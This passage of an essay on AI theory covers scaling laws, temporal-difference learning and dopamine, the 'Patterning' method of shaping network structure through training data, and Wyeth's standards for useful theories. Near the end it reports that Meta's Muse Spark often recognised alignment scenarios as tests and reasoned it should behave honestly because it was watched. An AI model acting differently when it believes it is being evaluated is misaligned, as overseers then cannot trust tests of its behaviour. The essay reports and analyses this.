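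Khatri and colleagues used this method to build a recipe, then fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000, a fairly short extrapolation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such predictions were highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computing used for the fit, but less reliable in coding and planning.

Scaling laws are empirical regularities, not theorems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says they may break down beyond the range people have tested. It adds that they predict technical measures, not usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved as the laws predicted. The laws also don't cover every choice a builder makes. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla law doesn't help with settings such as the learning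 rate.

### A method that later described the brain

Reinforcement learning itself developed largely in the opposite order. Mathematicians defined Markov decision processes in the 1950s to solve planning problems, and Arthur Samuel soon afterwards wrote a draughts program that improved its evaluation of a position by comparing it with its evaluation of later positions. In 1988 Richard Sutton gave this idea a general form, called temporal-difference learning. Each state has a value V, an estimate of the reward still to come. After each step the program calculates an error

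δ = reward + V(next state) − V(present state)

and moves V(present state) by a fraction of δ.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time and is always followed by juice, which is worth 1. The learner starts with no expectations and corrects half of each error.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
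| 20 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| 21, without juice | almost 1 | almost −1 |

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived, but after the monkeys had learned to expect it, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these neurons carry a temporal-difference error. An algorithm again came before the biological finding when researchers at DeepMind built programs that predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average, and then found signs of such predictions in the dopamine neurons of mice.

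So builders had a good method before anybody knew that it described part of the brain. But description still played a part, because Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto had drawn on psychologists' mathematical models of how animals learn to associate a signal with food. Those models described behaviour and left out the neurons, yet they were enough to suggest a method. Later research on neurons mainly confirmed that something similar had evolved in the brain.

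### Choosing data to produce a structure

Scaling laws predict how well a model will perform, but not what internal structure it will have. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to control that structure by choosing it first and then working out which training data would produce it. This reverses the task of interpretability researchers, who work out the internal structure of a network that has already been trained.

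Wang and Murfet rely on singular learning theory, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. They measure how much some feature of a network's structure would change if one kind of data counted for slightly more in training. A table of these responses, χ, gives

change in structure = χ × change in data

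which one can reverse:

change in data = χ† × wanted change in structure.

The symbol χ† denotes the operation that finds the smallest suitable change in the data. For example, if giving 1% more weight to one kind of text raises a measurement by 0.2, a builder who wants to raise it by 0.6 gives that text 3% more weight. DragonGod's argument depends on constructor theorems being usable in both directions like this, although here the builder has to measure the responses.

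Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit, which helps a language model to continue repeated phrases. If "the cat" occurs early in a text, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after a later "the". They used their measurements to find the tokens most closely connected with this circuit, then trained 16 small models in which those tokens had zero, one, two or four times their normal weight. The circuit hardly formed at zero weight, and it formed earlier and more strongly when the weight was above normal. This is only a modest test of the theory, because someone could have guessed that removing repeated phrases would stop a model from learning to continue them.

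The other experiment is harder to explain by common sense. The networks had to learn whether a sequence of brackets is correct. Two rules fit all the training data:

- Equal-Count: accept the sequence if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nested: accept it only if each closing bracket also matches an earlier opening one.

The rules classify sequences such as "())(" differently, and the researchers left these sequences out of training. A network's answers on them show which rule it has learned.

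Both rules have zero loss on the training data, so the theory uses another quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, to predict which one wins. It measures how quickly the region of good parameter settings shrinks as we demand a lower loss:

λ = −log₂(volume with loss below ε/2 ÷ volume with loss below ε), as ε goes to zero.

For a network with one parameter w and a loss of w², the settings with a loss below ε cover a width of 2√ε. Halving ε divides that width by 2^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, halving ε divides the width by only 2^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. When two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning from n examples favours the one with the lower λ by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1/4, the factor is about 10. Bayesian learning therefore favours a broad optimum over a narrow one, as evolution does in Wentworth's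 dial example.

A builder can therefore try to discourage a rule by adding examples that raise its λ. Wang and Murfet's measurements suggested that sequences such as "(())))", which are correct except for two extra closing brackets, would raise λ for Nested, and that others, such as "))(())", would raise it for Equal-Count. Both rules reject all these sequences, so the new examples don't directly show which rule is right. The researchers trained 100 networks on each set of data, then tested them on sequences left out of training, counting Nested's answers as correct. Average accuracy was 31% with the original data, 0.4% with the examples meant to discourage Nested, and 50% with those meant to discourage Equal-Count.

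Both changes went in the predicted direction, but the second did so for a different reason. The added examples were expected to raise λ for Equal-Count, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggested that the theory, which deals with infinitely small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large. A builder who wanted Nested would still get it only about half the time. She would also need to have already trained networks of both kinds and identified which were which, because the researchers made their measurements on such networks. If she already knows where the rules disagree and which one she wants, it would be simpler to add "())(" to the training data with the right answer. Patterning would be more useful where she can't write down such examples.

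The networks were small, with at most a few million parameters, and nobody has proved the theory's assumption that ordinary training finds the solutions Bayesian learning would favour. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites a follow-up on using patterning to correct biased reward models, the networks that score other models' answers during training.

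### Wyeth's standards

Wyeth, who distinguished modelling from implementation, also proposed three standards for judging whether a theory of intelligence will be useful:

- Robust definitions: arbitrary choices in the mathematics shouldn't matter, and the theory should still roughly work when its assumptions are slightly false. Turing's model of a computer does well on the first count, because adding symbols to its alphabet doesn't change what it can compute.
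- Self-optimisation: if the theory leaves some quantities open, there should be a way to learn them from experience.
- Continuous relaxation: it should be possible to turn the theory into something that improves through many small adjustments, as neural networks do in training. Wyeth expected people to dispute this one, and wasn't sure why small adjustments work so much better than searching through separate options.

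Temporal-difference learning does well on all three standards. Its algorithms often work in robotics, where the Markov assumption is only roughly true. It learns its values from experience, and builders could replace the original table of values with a neural network. AIXI does worse on the first standard because it depends on the choice of programming language. Wyeth thought Markov decision processes were less elegant than AIXI but had been far more useful in practice. The neocognitron learned its own features, but it lacked a good continuous relaxation until later builders trained similar networks by adjusting every connection slightly to reduce the error.

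The first standard is the hardest for scaling laws to meet. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out that the fitted constants depend on the network's design, the data and the training procedure, and that nobody knows what produces these laws or when they fail. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis and found that its advice held up. Developers can remeasure the constants by training small models, which satisfies the second standard. Patterning meets the second and third standards by design, since it uses measured responses to small changes in data, but its bracket experiment shows how it can go wrong with larger changes.

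Wyeth also divided theories by what they are meant to help choose. An action theory is about the best action. A policy theory is about the best rule for acting when others may be able to read the rule, as an opponent with a copy of your program could. An agent theory is about the best way to physically build an agent, given the limits on its computing. Wyeth considered action theory clearly useful, but knew of no practical application of a policy theory and thought that general agent theories hadn't inspired any algorithms. Temporal-difference learning belongs to action theory. The neocognitron, scaling laws and patterning don't fit any of his categories, because they describe perception or training rather than choice. This gives some support to DragonGod's view that a useful theory needn't be about agents.

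### Capable systems without a theory

One objection to DragonGod's argument is that developers built today's most capable systems with scaling laws nobody can explain and much trial and error. His own forecast of October 2026 supports this objection, because he thought scaling up existing techniques could be enough even if the fundamental problems of general intelligence remained unsolved. If he is right, developers can build a powerful system without a descriptive theory.

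A defender can reply that people can build a capable system without knowing what other properties it will have. Chinchilla is a small example. Its designers correctly predicted that it would have a lower loss than Gopher, but their formula predicted only loss. In 25,000 samples of text from each model, Chinchilla was no less toxic than Gopher, with an average toxicity score of 0.087 compared with Gopher's 0.081.

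Muse Spark is a more worrying case. Meta wrote that the model was on a "predictable and efficient scaling trajectory". But when the testing organisation Apollo Research examined a nearly finished version, it found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often identified scenarios as tests and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta found early evidence that this awareness may have affected the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, but didn't consider the problem serious enough to delay the release. Evaluation awareness makes it less reliable to test the finished product, which is the usual alternative to theory.

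The reply shows that builders lack something, but it doesn't show that a formal theory can supply it. Of the cases here, only patterning is meant to give a builder control over how a model behaves outside its training data. To use it against evaluation awareness, the builder would first need to find a measurable internal structure that produces the behaviour. Wang and Murfet acknowledged that the connection between their measurements and safety properties still needs study.
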